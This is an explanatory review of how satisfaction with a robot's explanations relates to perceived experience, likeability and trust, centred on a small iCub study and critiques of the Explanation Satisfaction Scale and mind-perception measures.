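# Satisfaction with a robot's explanations and how the robot is perceived: experience, likeability and trust

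## The four judgments and the study that linked them

Robots that work among people often have to explain their actions. A hospital delivery robot that stops in a corridor may announce that someone is blocking its way, and a warehouse robot may show on a screen which box it has recognised. Engineers add these explanations because a robot that acts on its own can confuse or alarm the people around it, and because they hope people will trust a robot more readily if they understand it. Researchers in human-robot interaction (the study of how people and robots deal with one another) often test whether an explanation works by showing it to people and giving them a questionnaire.

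Many of these questionnaires also ask how likeable the robot is, how far one would trust it, and whether it seems capable of feeling anything. People who are satisfied with a robot's explanations may also like it more, trust it more and credit it with more capacity to feel. A small 2024 study of the humanoid robot iCub gave some support to parts of this idea. It also met most of the difficulties involved in running or judging such a study.

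### The four judgments

Explanation satisfaction is how far a user feels that an explanation was adequate. If a navigation system announces a detour because of an accident ahead, a driver who thinks "fair enough" and turns off is satisfied. The driver may have no idea how the system learned of the accident, and there may not even be one. Satisfaction is therefore a feeling that users report, not a test of their understanding. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) presented a satisfaction scale for explainable AI systems in general, which the iCub team later adopted. They define satisfaction by how well users feel they understand what is being explained, and they use separate measures for what users actually know.

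Perceived experience is how far people credit a robot with a capacity to feel, for example pain, fear or joy. Someone who trips over a robot vacuum cleaner and apologises to it is, at least for a moment, treating it as able to feel. "Experience" here does not mean the user's practice with robots, and crediting a robot with feelings does not show that it has them. The term comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), in which visitors to a website compared 13 characters, including a baby, a chimpanzee, God and a robot called Kismet, on mental capacities such as hunger or memory. The capacities fell into two groups. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy, and agency included self-control, memory and planning. Perceived agency is how far people credit a robot with a capacity to plan, remember and act.

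Likeability is a simpler judgment of how pleasant or friendly people rate the robot. A museum visitor may still find a guide robot likeable after it has led the group to the wrong room.

Affective trust rests on feelings, such as comfort and a sense of being cared for. A patient who relaxes when a care robot takes her arm has affective trust in it. Cognitive trust rests on judgments of competence and reliability, as when she lets the robot take her arm because it has not dropped anyone in two years. People can have a lot of one and little of the other; for example, most of us rely on cash machines without feeling cared for by them.

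### Why the four might go together

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations help users form a sound picture of how a system works, which in turn lets them develop appropriate trust. This does not imply that satisfied users will trust a robot more, because a clear explanation of a bad system ought to lower trust in it. The hypothesis also has little to do with comfort, so linking satisfaction to affective trust requires a further assumption, perhaps that a robot that explains itself comes across as considerate, much like a doctor who talks a patient through a procedure. That seems plausible, but it is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

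Gray and colleagues offer more direct evidence on perceived experience and likeability. The characters that people credited with more experience were also the ones that people liked more, and the same held for agency. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlations for liking and three similar judgments (wanting to save the character from destruction, wanting to make it happy, and believing that it has a soul) ran from .38 to .72. However, each survey dealt with a single capacity or judgment, so these correlations compare characters, not people. People may like dogs better than frogs and also think that dogs feel more, but it doesn't follow that, of two people looking at the same robot, the one who credits it with more feeling likes it better.

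Another reason the four judgments are linked is that the same person usually gives all the ratings, on the same 1-to-7 scale, within a few minutes. Someone who rates generously or enjoys robots will tend to score everything high.

### Scales, correlations and p-values

A questionnaire scale is a set of statements or questions, called items, that are all meant to measure the same judgment. Typically, respondents rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the ratings into one score. Scales use several items because any single answer contains some error, such as from a misread word, a lapse in attention or a wrong click, and averaging partly cancels these errors.

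Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. Researchers often estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the number of items and with how strongly the answers to them are correlated. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of .86 for their satisfaction scale, which is high for a short scale. A high alpha means that the answers to the items tend to move together, but it does not show that the items measure what the scale's title says. For example, a scale titled "trust" could have a high alpha even if all its items were about the robot's charm.

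The iCub researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to see whether two scores go together. It compares only the order in which each score ranks people. Suppose five viewers are listed from the least to the most satisfied, and their ranks for liking the robot, also counted from the lowest, are 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The two orders nearly agree, and the coefficient is .80. Identical orders would give 1, exactly opposite orders −1, and orders with no tendency to agree or disagree something near 0. Ranks suit questionnaire data because nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 3 on a scale is as large as the step from 5 to 6.

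Even if satisfaction and likeability were unrelated among people in general, a sample of 21 would still show some correlation by chance. The p-value is the probability, if there is no relation, of a coefficient at least as far from zero as the one observed. With p = .04, chance alone would produce such a coefficient in about 4 of every 100 samples of this size. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the finding is wrong. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below .05. A nonsignificant result is not evidence that no relation exists, because studies with small samples fail to detect many real relations.

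A confidence interval is the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the data. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. A correlation of .30 in 60 people has a 95% interval of roughly .05 to .51, so the true correlation is probably not zero, but it could be anything from negligible to quite strong. The interval is often more useful than the p-value for judging a small study because it shows how imprecise the estimate is.

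### How iCub explained itself

*A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation* (Bečková, Pócoš and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about an engineering problem called addressee estimation. When a robot is talking with several people, it has to work out whom each remark is for, or it will answer questions meant for someone else. The team, from Comenius University in Bratislava and the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa, gave this ability to iCub, a child-sized humanoid research robot. The first version of the paper, a 2024 preprint, included a 21-person study of how people perceived iCub's explanations.

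A neural network used pictures of the speaker's face and the position of the speaker's body to judge whether a remark was meant for the robot, someone to the left or someone to the right. On recorded conversations it reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 79%. If the network chose the robot, a language model composed a reply and iCub spoke it. Otherwise iCub turned towards the person it took to be the addressee. The software also kept a short-term memory of where people stood, which let it correct some mistakes. If iCub turned and nobody was there, the software treated the remark as meant for the robot. The system did not yet locate voices itself, so an experimenter told the robot where each one came from.

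The explanations reached people through four channels, which the researchers called verbal, embodied, visual/attentional and visual/functional.

In the verbal channel, after somebody had finished speaking, iCub said that it had relied on the speaker's non-verbal behaviour and identified which part of the remark had counted most towards its estimate. It also spoke when it corrected a mistake. The embodied channel was iCub's face, where coloured lights form the eyebrows and mouth. The mouth looked happy when the network's confidence was above 80% and neutral otherwise. The lights turned green when iCub was the speaker, red when it was the addressee and white when it had no role, and the eyebrows moved to suggest left or right.

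The two visual channels shared a 50-inch television behind the robot. The attentional display showed what the network was using. It included the camera picture with boxes around the faces, a heat map of the parts of the speaker's face that mattered most, and pictures of the face and body pose that grew or shrank with their weight in the estimate. The functional display showed how the system was running, with a simple map of who was on the left, on the right or in front, and each person's role in the conversation. It also had a diagram of the software in which the active parts lit up.

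These channels differed in content as well as form. Bečková and colleagues distinguish explainability (why something is happening) from transparency (what is happening). Speech gave something like a reason, while the face showed only the robot's conclusion and how confident the network was in it. So if people were less satisfied with the face than with the speech, the cause could be the channel or its content, and the study's design cannot separate the two.

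### Who took part and what they rated

The participants watched a video online rather than meeting the robot in person. In the video, the experimenters acted out conversations with iCub in a shopping mall, a restaurant and a home. It showed the scene from outside with the robot in the middle, an enlarged view of its face in one corner and the contents of the screen in another. A short introductory clip explained the visual displays, and viewers were told to pay attention to both the scene and the explanations. The network made two mistakes in the recorded conversations, and viewers could see iCub recover from them.

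The study had 21 participants, 10 men and 11 women. Ten were human-robot interaction researchers, five with a technical background and five from the humanities, and the other 11 were lay users. A researcher who builds robots may be more likely than a lay user to find a glowing mouth a poor explanation, and also more reluctant to credit a robot with fear or joy. Bečková and colleagues accounted for the difference between the two groups when they compared the channels, but their published tables of rank correlations pool all 21 people. If the groups differed in this way, a correlation could appear in the pooled data even if there were none within either group.

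After the video, everyone answered 7-point scales, which the team took from earlier work in several fields:

- The satisfaction items came from Hoffman and colleagues. Items on how useful and how intrusive each explanation was came from a 2021 study of a tutoring system by Conati and colleagues.
- For perceived experience and perceived agency the team drew on Gray and colleagues.
- The likeability items were an adaptation from Spaccatini, Pacilli and colleagues (2019), in *Sexualized Victims of Stranger Harassment and Victim Blaming*. This is a surprising source. It is an experiment on how far people blame women for harassment by strangers, and the authors' manuscript describes no likeability measure, so the citation does not settle which words the iCub viewers rated.
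- Affective and cognitive trust came from Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse (2019), in *The (fe)male robot*, a study of how a robot's body shape affects first impressions and trust.
- Warmth and competence came from a 2007 review by Fiske and colleagues of how people judge one another.

Viewers rated satisfaction, usefulness and intrusiveness separately for each of the four channels. They rated iCub as a whole, having watched it use all four. Nobody saw a version that explained itself only by speech or gave no explanation. A correlation between satisfaction with the facial lights and liking for iCub can therefore show whether viewers who were more satisfied with the lights also tended to like the robot more, but not whether having the lights affected how much they liked it.

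### What the 21 viewers answered

Viewers were least satisfied with the embodied explanations, which the robot gave through its face. These had a mean of 3.12 on a 7-point scale, below the midpoint of 4. The means for the other three channels were only slightly above the midpoint, between 4.14 and 4.54.

The three ratings of the explanations were related to one another. In every channel, viewers who were more satisfied with an explanation also found it more useful. Viewers who found an explanation intrusive tended to find it less useful, though this tendency was not significant for speech.

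| Channel | Satisfaction and usefulness | Satisfaction and intrusiveness | Usefulness and intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | .479 (p = .028) | −.117 (p = .614) | −.332 (p = .142) |
| Embodied | .611 (p = .003) | −.223 (p = .332) | −.644 (p = .002) |
| Visual/attentional | .728 (p = .001) | −.378 (p = .091) | −.650 (p = .001) |
| Visual/functional | .666 (p = .001) | −.624 (p = .003) | −.554 (p = .009) |

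Viewers' satisfaction with the embodied explanations, which iCub conveyed through its face, correlated with perceived experience, or how much capacity to feel they credited the robot with (.449, p = .041), and with likeability (.588, p = .005). Satisfaction with the speech or with either of the screen displays did not correlate significantly with any of the robot perceptions.

Affective trust did not correlate with satisfaction in any modality, so the study is not evidence that satisfying explanations make people feel more trust in a robot.

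Affective trust did correlate with two other ratings of the explanations. It was higher among viewers who found one of the screen displays more useful (.456), as one would hope, but also among viewers who found the other display more intrusive (.634). The second correlation is hard to explain. Viewers who found either display intrusive also tended to find it less useful, so if anything one would expect intrusiveness to go with less trust. The preprint gives p = .02 for this correlation, which cannot be right; for a coefficient of that size in 21 people, it should be about .002. Even so, comparing this many pairs of scales in so small a sample is likely to produce some strange coefficients by chance, and the more welcome correlations from the same set of comparisons could also be due to chance.

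### How the authors read it

Bečková and colleagues took the results as a sign that a robot's embodied behaviour matters for explanation. On this reading, designers should pay attention to the face because, although it was the least satisfying channel, it was the only one where satisfaction was related to how people saw the robot.

This is a reasonable suggestion from an exploratory study, but there is another reading that has less to do with explanation. iCub signalled high confidence by looking happy. A viewer who takes the happy mouth literally may well think the robot feels joy, find it friendly, and feel that its face communicates well, without learning anything about how it decides whom a remark is for. Speech and heat maps don't make the robot look happy, so this reading would also predict a correlation only for the face. The results can't distinguish between the two readings because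 nobody measured whether viewers knew what the lights and the mouth meant.

The correlations between satisfaction and the robot perceptions, including the figures of .449 and .588, appear only in the 2024 preprint. In the peer-reviewed article, published in *Computer Vision and Image Understanding* in 2025, Bečková and colleagues replaced the 21-person study with a new study of 60 lay users and a different analysis that starts from the usefulness of explanations. They still argue for using several channels, but they are more cautious about the face, writing that non-verbal behaviour can be ambiguous and that the embodied channel needs careful design.

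## Measuring satisfaction with explanations

Both iCub studies took their satisfaction items from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale (Hoffman et al., 2018), which researchers were still using in 2026. The scale is short and easy to administer, but it has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests.

### What the scale asks

Users rate eight statements about an explanation from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The right-hand column below is an interpretation and not part of the scale.

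| The explanation... | What the item comes closest to measuring |
|---|---|
| lets me understand how the system works | Self-assessed understanding |
| is satisfying | Satisfaction |
| has sufficient detail | Quality of the explanation |
| seems complete | Quality of the explanation |
| tells me how to use the system | Usefulness |
| is useful to my goals | Usefulness |
| shows me how accurate the system is | Self-assessed understanding |
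| lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to | Trust |

Only one item is directly about satisfaction. The total score is closer to a measure of people's general good opinion of the explanation, and two people can get the same score for different reasons. The last item also overlaps with trust questionnaires, which matters if a study correlates satisfaction with trust. The item table in the journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), has only seven items and leaves that one out, so it helps to check which version a study used.

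### How the items were chosen

Hoffman and colleagues wrote nine statements based on earlier psychological work and presented them at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, a US military research agency. Thirty-five attendees rated each statement as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The team kept a statement if more than half of them called it essential or useful. This criterion is lenient, since a statement could pass without anyone calling it essential. An index of agreement, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged .60 among computer scientists but only .43 among people with doctorates, below the benchmark of .50 that the team cites. The team still interpreted the results as reasonably high agreement.

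The researchers dropped one statement, which said that the explanation contained irrelevant details, because many attendees found it confusing. It was also the only statement where agreement meant dissatisfaction. Without it, someone who ticks "agree" for every statement gets a high score, and researchers can't distinguish them from someone who was very satisfied with the explanation.

The alpha of .86 comes from this stage of the work. Hoffman and colleagues report it alongside the attendees' ratings but do not specify whose answers they used. If they used the attendees' answers, people who thought one item necessary tended to think the others necessary too. That would tell us little about how consistently users answer when rating an actual explanation. The alpha is also inconsistent with the reported average correlation between items of .71. Eight items with that average would have an alpha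 of about .95, while an alpha of .86 corresponds to an average of about .43.

### The test with eight volunteers

The team then checked whether the scale distinguished good explanations from bad ones. They call this discriminant validity, though the term usually refers to whether two questionnaires measure different things. Eight students and junior researchers from Hoffman's institute rated explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works or how phones give directions. Experts had written the good explanations, and the team wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements.

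The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00. The difference is large, about 1.5 standard deviations, but with so few people it was not significant (p < .08). The preprint reports F = .455, which cannot produce that p-value. F = 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 27 points, which means the scale might separate good explanations from bad ones very sharply or hardly at all.

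The mean of 42.75 is odd too, because eight items scored from 1 to 5 add up to 40 at most. Perhaps the volunteers answered all nine of the original items.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded from the two tests that the scale is valid, which seems too strong. At best, they showed that it responds to explanations written to be bad. Robot studies usually compare explanations that are all fairly reasonable, and nobody tested whether the scale can rank those. They also didn't test a well-written explanation that was wrong. The scores for the bad versions are a little worrying. A score of 30 points averages 3.3 over nine items or 3.75 over eight, so the volunteers were, on average, slightly on the satisfied side of neutral about explanations that the researchers had deliberately spoiled.

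### Later tests

Newer studies have mostly checked reliability. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) gave a German translation of the scale to 196 people and found an alpha of .746. One group saw only accuracy percentages for an image classifier, while the other also saw a visual map of where the classifier was uncertain. The researchers expected the map to be more satisfying, but the groups differed by only 0.11 points on the five-point scale (p = .248). The small difference may be accurate, since some participants in both groups wrote that parts of their explanation were unclear.

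Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, reworded the items so that people could rate three explanations together. Their alpha was .74, though with 20 participants the true value could be anywhere from about .5 to .9. Half the participants were machine learning experts and half were novices. The novices tended to be more satisfied (p = .082), and the experts were more critical of how detailed and complete the explanations were. This is a reason to be cautious about samples that mix experts and novices, as the 21-person iCub study did.

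Both alphas are acceptable, but an alpha of .74 means that about a quarter of the variation in scores is random error, which weakens any correlation between satisfaction and another rating.

Neither team reports a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items with correlated answers and would show whether the eight items measure one thing or several. Two other studies have examined this kind of structure, but with different items, and their results differ.

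*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) used 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations. Such explanations describe what would have had to change for the system to decide differently, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned more. People rated their overall satisfaction and seven specific qualities. In a factor analysis of the seven qualities, feasibility, consistency, trust, fairness and completeness grouped together, while understandability was largely separate.

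In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), by contrast, satisfaction and understandability were almost impossible to tell apart, with a correlation of .99 in a statistical model that allowed for random error. In the study, 166 online shoppers compared two ways of explaining why software had judged a product review to be fake or genuine, a written list of reasons and highlighted words in the review.

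Differences in wording probably explain much of the disagreement. Domnich and colleagues asked people whether they had understood the phrasing. The shoppers judged whether an explanation was easier to understand, clearer and more revealing about how the AI reached its decision, which is much closer to what people mean by a satisfying explanation. The shoppers also rated every item by saying which of the two explanations was better. Someone who clearly prefers the written reasons will tend to favour them on every item, which raises the correlations. The study had only two satisfaction items, so the .99 is not a good estimate for the full scale, but it does suggest that people may not distinguish "I was satisfied" from "I felt I understood".

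Researchers who want separate scores could consider the survey in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Silva and colleagues. Its items fell into three groups, with alphas between .81 and .83: transparency, usability and simulatability (whether users feel able to apply the explanations to new cases). But the researchers identified these groups after collecting the data, so the groups still need to be confirmed in a new sample.

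### Satisfaction and usefulness

Perceived usefulness is how far a user says that an explanation helped. A passenger on a stopped train may be quite satisfied to hear that a signal has failed, even though there is nothing she can do with the information. In practice, though, ratings of the two tend to run close together. In the 60-person iCub study, Bečková and colleagues found these correlations between them:

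| Explanation modality | Satisfaction and usefulness |
|---|---|
| Verbal (speech) | .512 |
| Embodied (face) | .770 |
| Graphical (screen) | .711 |

Satisfaction with the face correlated strongly (.770) with how useful people found it. The correlation was lower for speech, which may mean that people distinguish the two judgments better when a robot talks. It could also be lower because satisfaction with speech varied less from person to person (a standard deviation of 0.89, against 1.37 for the face and 1.42 for the screen), and less variation tends to reduce a correlation.

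Some of the overlap may also come from the questionnaire, since two of the eight satisfaction items are about usefulness. And people may simply like explanations they can act on. Domnich and colleagues found that the two strongest predictors of satisfaction were feasibility (whether someone could make the suggested change) and trust that the change would have the promised result.

Ratings of satisfaction and usefulness can still give different results. The 60 viewers were significantly more satisfied with the screen than with the face, but they did not rate it significantly more useful. It therefore makes sense to measure both, although a finding about usefulness should probably not be treated as independent support for a similar finding about satisfaction.

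### Satisfaction and quality

Hoffman and colleagues also wrote an Explanation Goodness Checklist. Its seven yes-or-no questions are nearly the same as the satisfaction items, covering qualities such as detail, completeness and accuracy. Researchers who did not build the system use the checklist to assess the explanation itself, whereas users complete the satisfaction scale after working with the system. An explanation can score well on the checklist but poorly on the satisfaction scale, for instance if it is thorough but arrives while the user is busy.

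Experts can also check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the real reasons for a decision, which users usually can't do. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that a well-formulated and convincing explanation may still not give those reasons, and that user ratings cannot show whether it does.

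iCub's screen is a good example. Its pictures of the speaker's face and body pose grew or shrank with their weight in the network's estimate. When Bečková and colleagues analysed the network, they found that it almost always gave the two equal weight, with an average of .50 and a standard deviation of only .04. If the same was true in the video, the pictures hardly changed size and told viewers very little. The viewers could not have known this. They gave the screen as a whole, which also carried four other displays, a mean satisfaction of 5.03 out of 7.

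### Satisfaction and understanding

The most serious mistake is to confuse feeling that one understands with actually understanding. *Measures for explainable AI* warns that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is patchy or wrong.

A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but contains no information, such as a robot announcing that it turned left because its software selected a left turn. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested placebo explanations in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using a prototype that recommended food. They divided 30 people into groups that received real explanations, placebo explanations or none. Placebo and real explanations produced similar levels of trust. The study was small, and because it measured trust, it is only indirect evidence about satisfaction. But it suggests that a placebo would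 be a useful control in studies of satisfaction. If people are as satisfied with the placebo as with the real explanation, their satisfaction cannot be due to what the explanation told them.

Other studies compare people's opinions with their performance. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, ran two online experiments and a smaller think-aloud study, and found that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they made decisions with the system's help. Domnich and colleagues describe two studies of counterfactual explanations. Van der Waa and colleagues found that these explanations raised satisfaction and trust without significantly improving people's ability to predict what the system would do, while Wang and Yin found that they improved prediction but did not reliably raise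 confidence or trust.

So people can become more satisfied without understanding more, and can understand more without feeling much better about the system. Satisfaction is the right measure for testing whether people like a robot more when its explanations please them, but not for testing whether they like it more because they understand it.

### Choices for a new study

Users should see the robot act and explain itself before they rate it or its explanations. The iCub viewers answered after watching all three scenes, so their ratings depended on memory and perhaps on how the last scene went. Asking after each explanation avoids this, but it interrupts the interaction and makes people focus on explanations more than they normally would. A short rating after each scene seems a reasonable compromise.

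If the study also tests understanding, it is better to ask about satisfaction first. People tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated systems, and having to explain what they know can correct this. Taking the test first could therefore lower their satisfaction ratings.

**What to rate.** Comparing speech, face and screen requires a separate rating for each. These ratings are less suitable for a correlation with likeability when people rate how much they like a robot that used all three, as in the iCub studies. In that case it helps to add a rating of the robot's explanations as a whole. Asking which of two explanations is better, as the study of fake reviews did, works well for choosing a design. But it doesn't measure how satisfied people are, so it can't be used to correlate satisfaction with other ratings. Someone may prefer one explanation while thinking both are poor.

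The items need more rewording than replacing "software" with "robot", because most of them ask how a system works in general, whereas robots mostly explain single actions. A delivery robot that says someone is blocking its way has given a good reason for stopping, but it would still score poorly on "I understand how the robot works". A fairer item is "I understand why the robot stopped". The item about how to use the system makes little sense for people who only watch a video, and researchers who measure trust separately can drop the trust item.

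Existing questionnaires may also lack items that a robot study needs. Wachowiak and colleagues note that researchers developed many of them with disembodied systems in mind, such as software that makes loan decisions. A robot has to get someone's attention without being rude or interrupting, and can explain itself with gestures or lights, so a study may need extra items on timing and on whether people noticed the signal. After changes like these, the published alphas no longer apply. Researchers should try the new version on a few people, recalculate its reliability and publish the exact wording.

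Neither iCub study tested how well people understood the robot. The most practical test to add is probably a prediction test, in which people see a new situation and say what the robot will do. For iCub, a clip could stop just as someone finishes speaking, and viewers could say whether the robot will reply, turn left or turn right. Viewers who guessed would be right about a third of the time.

The correct answer has to be what the robot did, even when it was mistaken. iCub usually identifies the addressee correctly, so viewers who ignore the explanations and follow the conversation will also predict its choices well. The test therefore needs some clips in which the robot chose the wrong addressee, and a comparison group that saw no explanations.

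A harder version is to ask people what would have to change for the robot to act differently, for example what the speaker should have done to get a reply from iCub. Another option is to pause the interaction at several points and ask people what the robot knows, such as where it thinks people are standing. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends using more than one method, because people who do well on one test of understanding don't always do well on another. It also suggests asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it.

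For iCub's face, a much simpler test would do: ask viewers what the happy mouth and the green lights mean.

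## Measuring perceived experience and likeability

In the 21-person iCub study, perceived experience and likeability were the two judgments of the robot that correlated with satisfaction with its face. Both are easy to measure but harder to interpret, because most people think robots feel very little, which makes any correlation with perceived experience fragile, and because likeability scales share some words with warmth scales.

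### How Gray and colleagues arrived at two dimensions

Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys. In each survey, a respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of the 13 characters on one question, such as which of the two was more capable of feeling pain. Eighteen versions of the survey covered mental capacities and six covered personal judgments such as liking. Seven of the characters were human: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and the robot Kismet.

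Respondents saw only a photo and a short description of each character. The descriptions are in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The one for Kismet describes a "sociable" robot that responds to people with its gaze, facial expressions, posture and babbling.

The researchers averaged the answers to give each character a score on each capacity, then calculated how strongly the capacities were correlated across the 13 characters. They ran a principal components analysis, a type of factor analysis that replaces many correlated scores with a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions, experience and agency, accounted for 97% of the variation. A capacity's loading on a dimension is its correlation with that dimension. Hunger loaded .97 on experience and .15 on agency, while self-control loaded .18 on experience and .97 on agency.

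Consciousness, pride and joy were much less clear-cut. Consciousness and pride both loaded .71 on experience and .69 on agency, while joy loaded .67 on experience and .60 on agency. Gray and colleagues counted all three as experience because they loaded slightly higher on it.

The paper reports that experience explained 88% of the variation and agency 8%, but these percentages describe the dimensions before rotation, a standard step that makes dimensions easier to interpret. The loadings after rotation imply about 48% for each. The unrotated figures show that most of the differences between the characters ran along a single line, from no mind at all to the mind of a human adult. The analysis used only 13 characters, fewer than the 18 capacities, so different characters might have produced somewhat different dimensions.

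According to the summary in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), Kismet was perceived to have moderate agency, between that of the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl, and about as much experience as the dead woman.

### How many dimensions there are

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that this method shows how people compare characters rather than how they think mental capacities fit together. People who filled in a survey about pain, for example, did not have to think about joy at the same time. The researchers therefore asked people to rate 40 capacities of a single character. In the first study, 200 people judged a beetle and 205 judged a robot. They then repeated the study, had another 200 people judge the beetle and the robot side by side, and finally used 21 entities ranging from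 a stapler to an adult human.

All four studies produced three groups of capacities, which Weisman and colleagues called body (hunger, pain and fear, for example), heart (pride, embarrassment and guilt) and mind (remembering, seeing and working toward a goal). When they used the original method, they found experience and agency again. So both results seem sound, and the disagreement comes mostly from the two methods.

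The table shows how some of the experience items loaded in the original analysis and in the first study by Weisman and colleagues.

| Capacity | Experience | Agency | Body | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 | .92 | −.01 |
| Fear | .93 | .31 | .83 | .26 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 | .92 | .09 |
| Pleasure | .85 | .51 | .75 | .41 |
| Joy | .67 | .60 | .53 | .68 |
| Pride | .71 | .69 | .29 | .84 |
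| Embarrassment | .70 | .65 | .20 | .85 |

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions, using several sets of capacities and different samples. One of them, affect, is close to experience and includes hunger, pain and joy. The other two divide agency into moral and mental regulation (such as having values and deliberating) and what Malle calls reality interaction (such as perceiving, remembering and communicating). When people said which capacities they would *want* a robot to have, affect could also split, with stress and pain in one dimension and happiness and gratitude in another. However, *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2023), a factor analysis of ratings by 181 people, supported the original two dimensions.

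For someone choosing items, the number of dimensions matters less than which capacities group together. Hunger, pain and fear group together under both methods. Researchers often use pain, fear and joy as the standard examples of experience, but joy does not stay with the other two under both methods. Suppose iCub's happy mouth raises the average rating for joy from 2 to 5 and leaves pain and fear at 1. The average of the three rises from 1.33 to 2.33, which could suggest that viewers credited the robot with more feeling in general, even though only the joy rating changed.

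None of these analyses quite fits a study in which everyone rates the same robot. Weisman and colleagues came closest, but their first study combined ratings of beetles and robots. This is probably why the capacity to do computations had a loading of −.73 on body. People think that beetles get hungry and robots compute, so the two capacities rarely went together. When everyone rates iCub, these differences disappear, and the capacities may group differently. A large study can check this with its own factor analysis. With 21 or 60 people, the result would be too unstable to be much use, so it is better to report the items separately.

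### Where people place robots and AI now

Ladak and colleagues surveyed 975 people in the United States about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Each person saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of about half of them. Perceived experience was the average of two ratings from 0 to 100, one for the capacity to feel pain and one for the capacity to feel pleasure.

The robot vacuum cleaner Roomba had the lowest mean experience rating of the AI systems, at 4.86, barely above a plate at 3.64. ChatGPT's rating did not differ significantly from a rock's. Jennie, a robotic puppy for companionship, had the highest, at 16.87, which was well below an ant's. Adult humans scored 96.93. The AI systems' agency ratings were higher and more varied, from 21.85 for Jennie to 39.42 for Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. Jennie ranked last of the 14 AI systems on agency but first on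 experience, so a study that measured only "mind" in general would not have shown that people rated it highest on experience.

These people judged most of the systems from a picture and a caption, but *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) found low ratings for experience even after a real conversation. Passers-by at fairs, shops, a museum and other public places talked to an AI companion called Jackie for 15 minutes. Beforehand, they rated AI in general at 2.31 out of 7 for experience and 4.24 for agency. Afterwards, they rated Jackie at 2.29 and 3.92. The average for experience was close to the bottom of the scale even though the researchers had told a randomly chosen group that Jackie had a deep mind and emotion.

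The two sets of ratings are not directly comparable. A mean of 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about a fifth of the way up the scale, which is higher than the rating of any AI system in the larger survey. The conversation could explain the difference, but the items and the people were also different, and participants gave AI in general much the same rating before they met Jackie.

Some people are much less sceptical than average. Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative US survey in which 10% of respondents believed that ChatGPT was sentient. In the Jackie study, individual scores for experience went up to 5.64. The mean can thus be low when many people see no feeling at all, even if a few see a good deal.

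### When most answers sit at the bottom

A floor effect occurs when so many people choose the lowest answers that a scale can no longer tell them apart. The made-up example below lists ten viewers, A to J, from least to most satisfied with a robot's explanations. The last column shows the rank correlation between satisfaction and perceived experience.

| Perceived experience | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Correlation |
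|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated from 0 to 100 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 35 | 20 | .94 |
| The same views, rated from 1 to 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | .68 |
| As above, but A answers 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | .13 |

On the finer scale, the more satisfied viewers nearly always rate the robot as having slightly more feeling. On the 7-point scale, eight of the ten viewers give the same answer, so most of the ordering is lost and the correlation falls to .68. That correlation depends almost entirely on the other two viewers, I and J. If the least satisfied viewer answers 4, perhaps because she takes the question less literally than the others, the correlation drops to almost zero.

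A floor effect usually makes a real relation look weaker than it is. In a small sample it can also produce a strong correlation by chance, if the two or three people who credit the robot with feeling also happen to be very satisfied. The correlation Bečková and colleagues found between perceived experience and satisfaction with iCub's face was only just significant, so different answers from one or two viewers might have made it nonsignificant. Their preprint plots satisfaction against likeability but not against experience, so readers can't see how many of the 21 viewers were at the bottom of the experience scale.

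A scale from 0 to 100 lets people express a slight doubt that a robot feels nothing, but those who are certain will still answer 0. Dropping the hunger item also helps, since almost nobody thinks that a robot gets hungry and the item mostly lowers the average. Malle left it out of one set of robot items for much the same reason.

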